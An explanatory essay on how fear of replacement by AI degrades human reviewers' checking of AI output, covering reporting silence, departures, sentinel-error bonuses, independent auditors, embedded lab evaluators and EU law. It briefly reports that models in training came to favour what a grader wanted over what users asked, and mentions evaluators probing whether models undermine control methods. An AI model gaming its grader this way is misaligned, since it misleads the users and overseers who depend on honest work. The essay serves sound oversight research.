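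Writing captions is common annotation work, but it differs from finding faults in an AI's output, and all the participants knew they would be finished in about 75 minutes. The result is still relevant to raters because their vendors can automate the auditing of ratings as well as the rating itself. A rater audited by an AI might write longer but less thoughtful explanations, even if the rater's job is safe. Vendors would still have a strong financial reason to use AI auditors. Almog and colleagues paid the graduate students $6,480 to grade all the captions, while ChatGPT graded them for $11.67 and a day of programming.

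## Whether threatened reviewers report problems, and who leaves

Suppose an engineer notices that AI-written code keeps switching off the same security check. If the engineer rejects each such change but tells no one, less alert colleagues will keep approving other changes with the same fault. Escalation means reporting the problem to a manager, a safety team or an outside body, in addition to dealing with the single item. The company also loses the warning if the engineer takes another job and nobody left on the team would notice the pattern.

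### Accidents that workers don't report

Workplace accidents offer useful evidence on whether people report problems, because researchers can compare how many accidents workers had with how many they reported. *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting* (Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta, 2013) makes this comparison for 786 employees of American organizations and 563 employees of Italian ones, in sectors where safety is especially important. Employees who felt secure reported nearly all of their accidents. As job insecurity increased, people had more accidents and left more of them unreported. An employer that counted only reported accidents would therefore underestimate the danger most among its least secure workers.

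*Comparing recall vs. recognition measures of accident under-reporting*, a later paper by the same researchers, tested two ways of measuring under-reporting among 440 Americans and 592 Italians. Both measures were related to job insecurity, so the finding doesn't depend on one style of question. However, both rely on people's own accounts, and a worried person may remember more minor injuries, not all of which a worker would be expected to report.

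Many people stay silent for other reasons. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites research by Probst and others in which workers left 81% of eligible injuries unreported at organizations with a poor safety climate, and still left 47% unreported where the climate was good.

### Why a report can cost someone their job

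*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used official records instead of questionnaires. It followed 205,170 men in manual jobs at Austrian manufacturing firms from 2000 to 2006. In an average month, 0.75% of the men lost their jobs. The risk was 0.15 percentage points (about a fifth) higher for those who had reported an accident in the past year. The estimate compares the same men with and without a recent report, but some of the increase may be because injured workers are less productive for a while.

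Workers also reported 2.1% fewer moderate accidents when their firm's monthly dismissal rate rose by 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation). Reports of severe accidents, which put people in hospital or left them disabled, did not change significantly. Boone and colleagues conclude that insecure workers hide accidents when they can.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks. Severe accidents also fell by an estimated 2% or so, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from no change. Firms that are dismissing people may have less work, and so fewer accidents of both kinds. Even if underreporting explains the whole fall, the fall is small.

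In the paper's model, a worker can be better off not reporting an accident. A firm has two workers, and with probability δ it will have to dismiss one of them. A worker who reports an accident gets a safer workplace, but the report also suggests that this worker is accident-prone. If the firm has to dismiss someone and only one of the two has reported, it dismisses that one. Reporting therefore raises the worker's risk of dismissal from δ/2 to δ, for example from 20% to 40%. Reporting is worthwhile only if the safer workplace outweighs the extra risk, which is more likely when the accident was serious.

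A reviewer who reports a fault in an AI system usually gains less from doing so than a worker who reports an injury, because the fix protects somebody else. But the report reveals a weakness in the product, not the reviewer, and may show a manager that the reviewer is worth keeping. If the manager is rewarded for launching on time, however, a reviewer who finds a reason to delay may be the first to lose their job.

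### People with little left to lose

In the model, silence protects a worker only while the employer is still choosing whom to dismiss. If an AI system is going to replace the whole team whatever anyone does, reporting a fault cannot make the reviewer's position worse. It doesn't bring the reviewer any lasting benefit either, so whether they report it should depend on how much they care about the people it could hurt. On this reasoning, reviewers would be quietest when managers have announced cuts but not who will lose their jobs, and would speak more freely once the decision is final.

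Some studies have found that employees who feel insecure in their jobs speak up less, others that they speak up more, and others no difference, according to *Voice and silence as immediate consequences of job insecurity* by Breevaart, Lopez Bohle and colleagues. The paper's own study asked 97 employees in Chile to fill in a questionnaire every Friday for five weeks. In weeks when people worried more about their jobs, they did not speak up significantly less or hold back significantly more.

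Two opposite effects may have canceled out. In weeks when people worried about their jobs, they felt less free, competent and connected at work, and people who felt that way spoke up less. Apart from this, worry was associated with speaking up slightly more, a result just short of statistical significance (p = .052). Some people may have been trying to prove their worth. The participants' insecurity was low, averaging 1.8 on a five-point scale, so the study offers little evidence about people who expect to be replaced.

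Other studies more clearly link job insecurity to silence. *Speaking up when feeling job insecure* found that insecure employees spoke up less, though the link was weaker among people who are especially responsive to rewards. Muñoz Medina, López Bohle and colleagues (2023) surveyed 137 employees of a Chilean retailer three times. Those who feared their jobs would get worse felt less attached to the company, and less attached employees spoke up less. Reviewers who expect to stay on in a duller job, auditing the AI that took over their old one, are in a similar position.

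These results may not carry over well to bad news. The questionnaire in the Chilean diary study covered things like ideas for changing inefficient policies, which many managers would be glad to hear. Telling a manager that the product is unsafe is riskier.

Workers on short contracts seem to speak less freely than permanent staff, which is some evidence against the idea that people with less to lose speak more freely. *Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety* (2017) found that workers in 15 European countries were less likely to report accidents when unemployment was high. Data from Italy and Spain suggested that temporary workers under-report them. A temporary job may not be worth much in itself, but the worker often needs the employer to renew it. So raters on short contracts may be less likely than permanent staff to resent the threat of replacement, as the Dutch survey of agency workers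 suggested, but more afraid to report a problem.

Some people remain afraid to speak openly after leaving a company. In interviews for NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), a former executive and another former employee criticized Meta's plan to automate product-risk reviews but asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, criticized it under his own name. Former employees may still need a reference or a job elsewhere in the industry, and those who have just been dismissed may be waiting for severance pay. These interviews can't show how common silence is, since journalists hear only from people who talk.

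### Who resigns after layoffs

Layoffs lead to resignations among the people who were meant to stay. Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, compared organizations in several industries and found that employees quit at higher rates in those that had downsized, partly because they felt less committed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* reports that cutting the workforce by 1% led to 31% more resignations the next year. At a company of 100 where ten people would normally resign, about 13 would do so after such a cut, or three extra resignations for the one person dismissed.

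The effect was weaker in organizations that tied employees to the workplace or convinced them that procedures were fair. It was stronger in organizations that helped employees develop their careers, presumably because those employees could more easily find another job. If so, a company that trains its reviewers well and then threatens to replace them may lose more of them.

Trevor and Nyberg studied whole organizations, so their data don't show whether the better workers left. A study of Swedish companies that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011 did examine this. The researchers' summary, Swedish House of Finance's *Talent in distressed firms*, reports that the most talented employees were 50% more likely than the average worker to leave as the company approached financial distress, and that the companies did not hire enough talented people to make up for the departures.

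The departures seem to have been voluntary. The researchers found no sign that distressed companies were firing talented people at a higher rate, which would have shown up as unemployment afterwards. In addition, many Swedish companies must dismiss their newest staff first, and talented employees left before their turn to be dismissed.

Talent here means general ability, which may differ from skill at finding an AI's mistakes. A company that replaces reviewers with AI may also be thriving, in which case its staff have no reason to fear its collapse. But the Swedish pattern probably arises because able people have better offers elsewhere. That applies to reviewers too, unless other employers are automating the same work, in which case the best reviewers might have nowhere better to go.

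### What a team loses with its best reviewers

Departures can weaken a team even if everyone who remains tries as hard as before. In an invented example, ten reviewers share a queue equally. Two are experts who catch 90% of ordinary faults and 80% of subtle ones. The other eight catch 80% of ordinary faults but only 10% of subtle ones. One fault in ten is subtle. When an expert leaves, the company hires someone who performs like the other eight, so nobody's workload changes.

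Suppose an update gives the AI a new subtle fault that appears in 20 outputs a week, two for each reviewer. Any reviewer who catches both realizes that they have the same cause and reports the pattern. The last row of the table shows the result if both experts stay but everyone reports only half of the patterns they notice.

| Team | All faults caught | Subtle faults caught | Chance that the company hears about the new fault within a week |
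|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 76% | 24% | 88% |
| One expert | 75% | 17% | 67% |
| No experts | 73% | 10% | 10% |
| Two experts, but half of all patterns go unreported | 76% | 24% | 56% |

If both experts leave, the share of all faults caught falls by only three percentage points. In a test with 200 known faults, chance could easily produce a drop that small. Yet the team catches fewer than half as many subtle faults as before, and the company will probably not hear about the new fault for weeks. If reviewers stay but don't report problems, the detection rates don't change.

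If 13% of the staff resign in a year and experts are 50% more likely to do so, each of the two experts has about a one-in-five chance of leaving. If they decide separately, the company has a 36% chance of losing at least one and a 4% chance of losing both. The chance of losing both could be higher, because the same announcement may persuade both to go, or one may follow the other to a new employer.

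The example also assumes that the company replaces an expert with an average reviewer. A company automating the work may not replace the expert at all, and the remaining reviewers would then also have more to check.

### Meta's product-risk reviewers

Meta's automation of product-risk review changed both the number of reviewers and what they could notice. Before 2025, according to NPR, product teams could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides which ones.

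Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but internal documents seen by NPR show it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said Meta made the layoffs of October 2025 because technology could now handle routine processes, so the company needed fewer people in some roles (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week.

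Even able, outspoken reviewers are less likely to notice that five teams are making the same mistake with teenagers' data if they see only the projects that teams choose to send and a sample of the AI's decisions, instead of every project. Product teams have little reason to catch what the reviewers miss. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

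Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes." The former executive who spoke to NPR before the layoffs expected the opposite, because products would launch faster with less scrutiny. Neither statement is a measurement of review quality. The two statements may not conflict, since an AI system could apply known privacy rules more consistently than people and still miss a harm that no rule describes.

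The remaining reviewers still audit the decisions of an AI system that has already replaced some of their colleagues. Their audits would be more informative if they judged a random sample of projects before seeing the AI's decisions, and if Meta then tracked which of those projects caused trouble after launch.

### Safety staff at AI laboratories

Safety and evaluation staff at AI laboratories who expect AI to take over their work would have some of the same reasons to leave or keep quiet. Their skills are rare, so each departure could greatly reduce a laboratory's ability to spot subtle problems. Some might leave early, while other laboratories still hire people for this work. Other staff might stay because they expect automation and think somebody should be watching when it happens.

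Reviewers who stay may find it harder to convince managers that a problem is real. Suppose an evaluator warns that the laboratory's new automated evaluator misses a certain kind of deception. The warning may be correct, but someone trying to save their job would say the same thing, which gives managers who want to release the model a convenient reason to discount it. An evaluator who expects that reaction may wait for overwhelming evidence before raising the problem, and by then the model may already be in use.

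## What might protect the quality of checking

The threat of replacement can worsen checking in different ways, so a remedy has to address the particular problem. Paying reviewers to catch errors may restore their effort, but it won't make them write down what they know. Nor will a ban on retaliation help if a moderator has stopped reading, though it may encourage an engineer to report a fault. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on people who check AI, so the case for most of them rests on theory or on other kinds of inspection.

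### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Paying reviewers for accuracy motivates less checking as an AI system improves, because errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues propose adding known errors to the reviewers' work. The employer shows the reviewer a wrong output on a random share ρ of the items, already knowing the right answer, and pays a bonus b if the reviewer corrects it. Reviewers know how common these sentinel items are, but not which items they are.

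Suppose a reviewer's effort e costs them c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e). If μ(b) is the value they put on the bonus, each item brings them, on top of their fixed pay, an average of

ρ·q(e)·μ(b) − c(e)

The AI's error rate does not appear here, because the bonus depends only on errors the employer has planted. The reviewer does best by raising effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

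ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e)

where q′ and c′ are the rates at which the chance of a catch and the cost rise with effort. In the paper's simplest case, q(e) is e, c(e) is e²/2 and a bonus of b is worth exactly b to the reviewer. The condition then becomes

e = ρ·b

The reviewer makes this effort on every item, since any of them might be a plant.

When 1% of items contain planted errors and the reviewer earns a bonus of 80 for catching one, effort is 0.80. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.64 per item, whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 0.1%. To get the same effort by paying for each correct answer, the employer would have to pay 16 per answer at an error rate of 5%, and 80 at 1%.

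Ordinary spot checks can't show how well a reviewer catches errors, because most of the items they cover are sound. If the manager planted errors in 1% of the 200 decisions the moderator checks each day, the moderator would face 20 planted errors in ten working days. The manager's spot checks find about one AI error in that time.

Bonuses for catching planted errors (sentinel items) suit reviewers who expect to be replaced, because they can keep earning them until the job ends. The planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare.

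So far, the evidence comes only from simulated annotators. Yin and colleagues combined sentinel items with a method for choosing which items to send to people, and used the labels to estimate quantities such as how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' post-election messages. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on a set of protein data. The simulated annotators responded to bonuses as the theory predicts. In a harsher test, they made only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. Real reviewers might differ in other ways, for example by resenting the sentinel items.

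### Where planted errors can fail

The scheme fails if reviewers can spot planted items before really checking them. Effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be a plant. If the bonus is 80 and the item looks so natural that the reviewer puts this chance at 0.25% instead of 1%, effort falls from 0.80 to 0.20. If the reviewer is sure it isn't a plant, effort falls to zero. Colleagues whose jobs are threatened but who are still on good terms could easily share tips on recognizing plants.

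Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make outputs with known errors. The employer can alter a sound output, which is cheap but may produce errors the AI would never make. Or it can reuse mistakes that reviewers once corrected, which look natural because the AI made them. But these include only mistakes that somebody caught, so the employer would be rewarding reviewers for finding the kinds of faults they already find. They also go out of date when a new version of the AI makes different mistakes.

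The simulations can't show whether people who catch planted faults also catch real ones. In the invented team of ten, the eight reviewers who miss most subtle faults would still score 80% if every planted fault were an ordinary one, and their employer would not know what they miss. The employer could pay more for catching subtle planted faults, but someone has to know about a subtle fault before they can plant it.

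To find out whether the scores reflect how well reviewers catch real faults, the employer would need an independent panel to recheck ordinary outputs thoroughly, and then compare each reviewer's catches of real faults with their catches of planted ones. At an error rate of 1%, the panel would have to recheck about 10,000 outputs per reviewer to find 100 real faults. A company could afford to do this occasionally, but hardly routinely.

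Bonuses for caught errors can also cause a threshold shift. In the model, reviewers must supply the right answer, so they gain nothing by rejecting everything. But a moderator who only approves or rejects posts could collect every bonus by rejecting them all. The employer can prevent this by including posts it knows are acceptable and deducting money for each one the moderator rejects.

Planted errors add little work. A moderator who handles 200 items in eight hours would spend about five minutes a day checking two of them, though someone also has to prepare them. The employer must also remove every planted error afterwards, because a wrong drug dose that a reviewer misses could otherwise reach a patient or be used to train the next model.

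### Promises about the job

Job guarantees, redeployment and severance change what reviewers expect to happen to them, which could reduce their stress and resentment and give them a reason to check properly. The illustrative model includes only the last of these effects. The table uses an AI error rate of 5% and, as before, a job worth 140 and a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a fault in an audited item.

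| Terms of employment | Checking effort |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of replacement, no promises | 0.17 |
| Guarantee against replacement, but not against dismissal for poor checking | 0.80 |
| Guarantee against any dismissal | 0.10 |
| 90% chance of replacement, with severance of 70 unless dismissed for poor checking | 0.49 |
| 90% chance of replacement, with severance of 70 however the job ends | 0.14 |

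Job security can reduce effort, as the third row shows. At the Italian bank, absence more than doubled once new staff had job protection, but that protection made it hard to dismiss people for poor work. A company can promise not to replace its reviewers with AI for two years and still dismiss those who approve everything without reading it. In the model, reviewers with that promise put in almost five times as much effort as those without it.

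A job guarantee motivates reviewers less as it runs out. If the job is guaranteed for 14 months and is worth 10 a month to the reviewer, dismissal costs the reviewer 140 at the start but only 10 in the last month, so effort in the model falls from 0.80 to 0.15. Severance can make up for this lost motivation if reviewers forfeit it by checking badly. If they get it regardless, the model predicts slightly less effort than with no severance, because they lose less by being dismissed. That fits with the Swedish plant closure, where workers who were satisfied with their severance felt fewer obligations to the company.

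An employer could also tie severance to how well raters check sentinel items in their final months. Suppose a rater has 60 working days left and checks 200 items a day, of which 1% are sentinel items. A payment of $3,000 for perfect checking comes to $25 for each of the 120 sentinel items, or 25 cents for each item read. A rater who earns $15 an hour and checks 25 items an hour gets 60 cents per item in wages. TikTok's settlement in Berlin included a bonus for not suing, and it could equally have offered one for careful moderation.

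An employer that pays reviewers for finding planted errors, and also chooses those errors, could save money by planting ones nobody could find. A reviewer who suspects this has no reason to try. A union or another third party could hold the money and inspect the planted errors.

Redeployment works like conditional severance, since reviewers who do well can look forward to another post. It should also make them more willing to teach the AI. But sales still fell at the closing bakery shops, even though most staff had been offered redeployment. An offer of duller or less secure work may not raise morale much.

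Promises can also backfire if staff feel betrayed, as the bakery staff probably did. A company that guarantees jobs for two years and then cancels after six months may get worse checking than one that promised nothing. Keeping a promise is expensive too, since guaranteeing 100 raters a year of full-time work at $15 an hour costs about $3 million in wages, even if a new model could do the job within months. And job guarantees don't solve incentive collapse, so the employer would still have to plant errors once the AI's own became rare.

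### Bargaining over what reviewers know

These measures give specialists little reason to write down knowledge that could train a replacement, unless the measures actually protect their future. Collective bargaining over work data addresses this problem directly, because it lets specialists charge for their knowledge as a group instead of undercutting each other by selling it separately.

An agreement could cover access to moderators' notes as well as the price. Professionals in the experiment by Song and colleagues shared more readily with human colleagues than with AI. A contract could therefore require that a moderator's notes on a difficult case go to the rest of the team at once, but let the company train AI on them only after paying for them or extending the moderators' jobs. The notes would then help the rest of the team check even while the company and the moderators were still negotiating.

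The company would have to keep its word about what it trains on, and reviewers would find that hard to verify. Bargaining is also hardest for the people with the least security. Raters are spread across dozens of vendors, often stay for about a year, and in many cases have never met a colleague. TikTok's Berlin staff went on strike and still did not win a collective agreement. A group with bargaining power could keep a dangerous weakness in the AI out of the training data until the company paid, so an agreement would need an exception for urgent safety problems.

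### Auditors who don't depend on the firm they check

The best experimental evidence that better incentives make inspectors more honest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Under the old system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

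*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

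Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

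In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump at the new-system plants when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. But the changes probably depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a plant could still avoid auditors with a reputation for honesty.

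A rating vendor that fears losing an AI company's business is in a similar position to Gujarat's old auditors. If an independent fund paid vendors and assigned them at random, they and their raters would have less reason to be lenient. This would address threshold shifts that come from wanting to please a client, but Gujarat's auditors were not also facing replacement by a machine in training. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the higher fee may have worked partly by giving auditors more to lose if they were caught cheating. A threat of replacement would weaken that incentive because raters would have less to lose.

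Repeat readings were also possible because an engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a lawyer may need an hour to establish whether a chatbot's legal advice is right. The regulator had real power over the plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators whose employers don't depend on those companies for money. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) explains in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом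 на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can demand redactions in certain categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, on differing terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like."

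| | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Random assignment | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement; OpenAI approves each person |
| Does the firm pay the evaluator? | No, a central fund does | No | No, but it covers computing costs |
| What can the firm keep from the public? | The report goes to the regulator | Information in set categories | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

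These evaluators are in a position to disagree with their host companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee who expected layoffs might have kept that opinion private.

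But readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions.

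The evaluators also still depend on the company for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that friendships between the two staffs compromise its independence. The comparison with Gujarat supports the first point, because a plant there could not send its assigned auditor away, while an AI company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator who wants access next year, when the models will be more dangerous, has a respectable reason to be tactful this year. Evaluators may also be tactful because they hope for a job at the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce that temptation.

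Six people can't recheck a company's daily output, so they won't make up for thousands of careless raters, but they could do more to help employees speak up about problems. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues, which gives a worried engineer someone to tell besides a manager. This looks harder at OpenAI. If an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees who fear losing their jobs are unlikely to make contact on those terms. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

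### What European law protects

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't protect the overseer's job. Article 14 requires the company that makes such a system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

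These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. It moves the date to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Social media moderation and general chatbots aren't on the high-risk list, so these rules wouldn't cover most moderators and raters anyway.

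Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee the algorithms that companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps use to assign work and suspend accounts. The companies must employ enough overseers and give them the authority to override the algorithms' decisions. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat overseers for doing this job. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to know whether overseers feel safer.

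Data protection officers, who monitor an organization's compliance with privacy law, have had similar protection since 2018. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids employers to tell these officers how to perform their tasks, or to dismiss or penalize them for doing so. It also requires them to report directly to top management. The same reporting line would help any AI reviewer whose immediate boss wants to launch on time.

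This kind of protection covers the reason for a dismissal, so it doesn't stop an employer from abolishing the job. The German company Leistritz, for example, dismissed its data protection officer in a restructuring that outsourced the work. German law allows employers to dismiss these officers only for just cause, and the German courts held that a restructuring wasn't one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may add this stronger protection to the GDPR's, as long as it doesn't undermine the regulation's aims. In a country without such a rule, an officer whose work really has gone to a contractor would have a much weaker case.

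In the model of accident reporting, a perfectly enforced ban on retaliation would lower the risk of dismissal for a worker who reports from 40% to 20%, the same as for one who stays silent. The worker would no longer have a reason to stay silent, but would still face that 20% risk. Likewise, a ban on retaliation would not stop a reviewer from losing their work to an AI system. It also would not encourage effort, because employers would not want to punish a reviewer for approving everything at a glance.

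### Letting an AI do the review

An employer could avoid the problem by automating the review. An automated reviewer has no job to lose, doesn't tire, and can read every item. It may well do better than a person who has stopped trying.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. A careful reviewer with an effort of 0.80 lets two faults through, while one who expects to be replaced and makes an effort of 0.17 lets about eight through. Suppose also that an automated reviewer can't recognize half of all faults, because it was trained on the same data as the system it checks, and catches 95% of the rest. It lets about five through. In this example, automating the review is an improvement only if the employer can't keep its human reviewers motivated.

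The system under review may also learn to please its reviewer. Apollo Research reports that during training in its earlier work with OpenAI, models increasingly favored what a grader seemed to want over what users had asked for. Replacing human graders with automated ones would not remove that tendency, and if nobody reads the outputs, it could be harder to notice.

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, so by that definition automated review can support oversight but can't replace it. In practice, people would move up a level and check the automated reviewer. They would see even fewer errors, so incentive collapse would be worse for each of them. But there would be fewer of them, and an employer that can't afford job guarantees and generous bonuses for 100 raters might be able to afford them for five. Five people would also see much less, and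 would have fewer colleagues who might notice what they miss.

Handing checking over to automated reviewers is risky because companies test them against human verdicts. Suppose the human reviewers have lost interest and approve eight of every ten faulty outputs. An automated reviewer that approves the same eight will match their verdicts and pass the test. To avoid this, a company could have people outside the threatened team label the test items, or include plenty of planted errors, for which the correct verdict doesn't depend on anyone's motivation.
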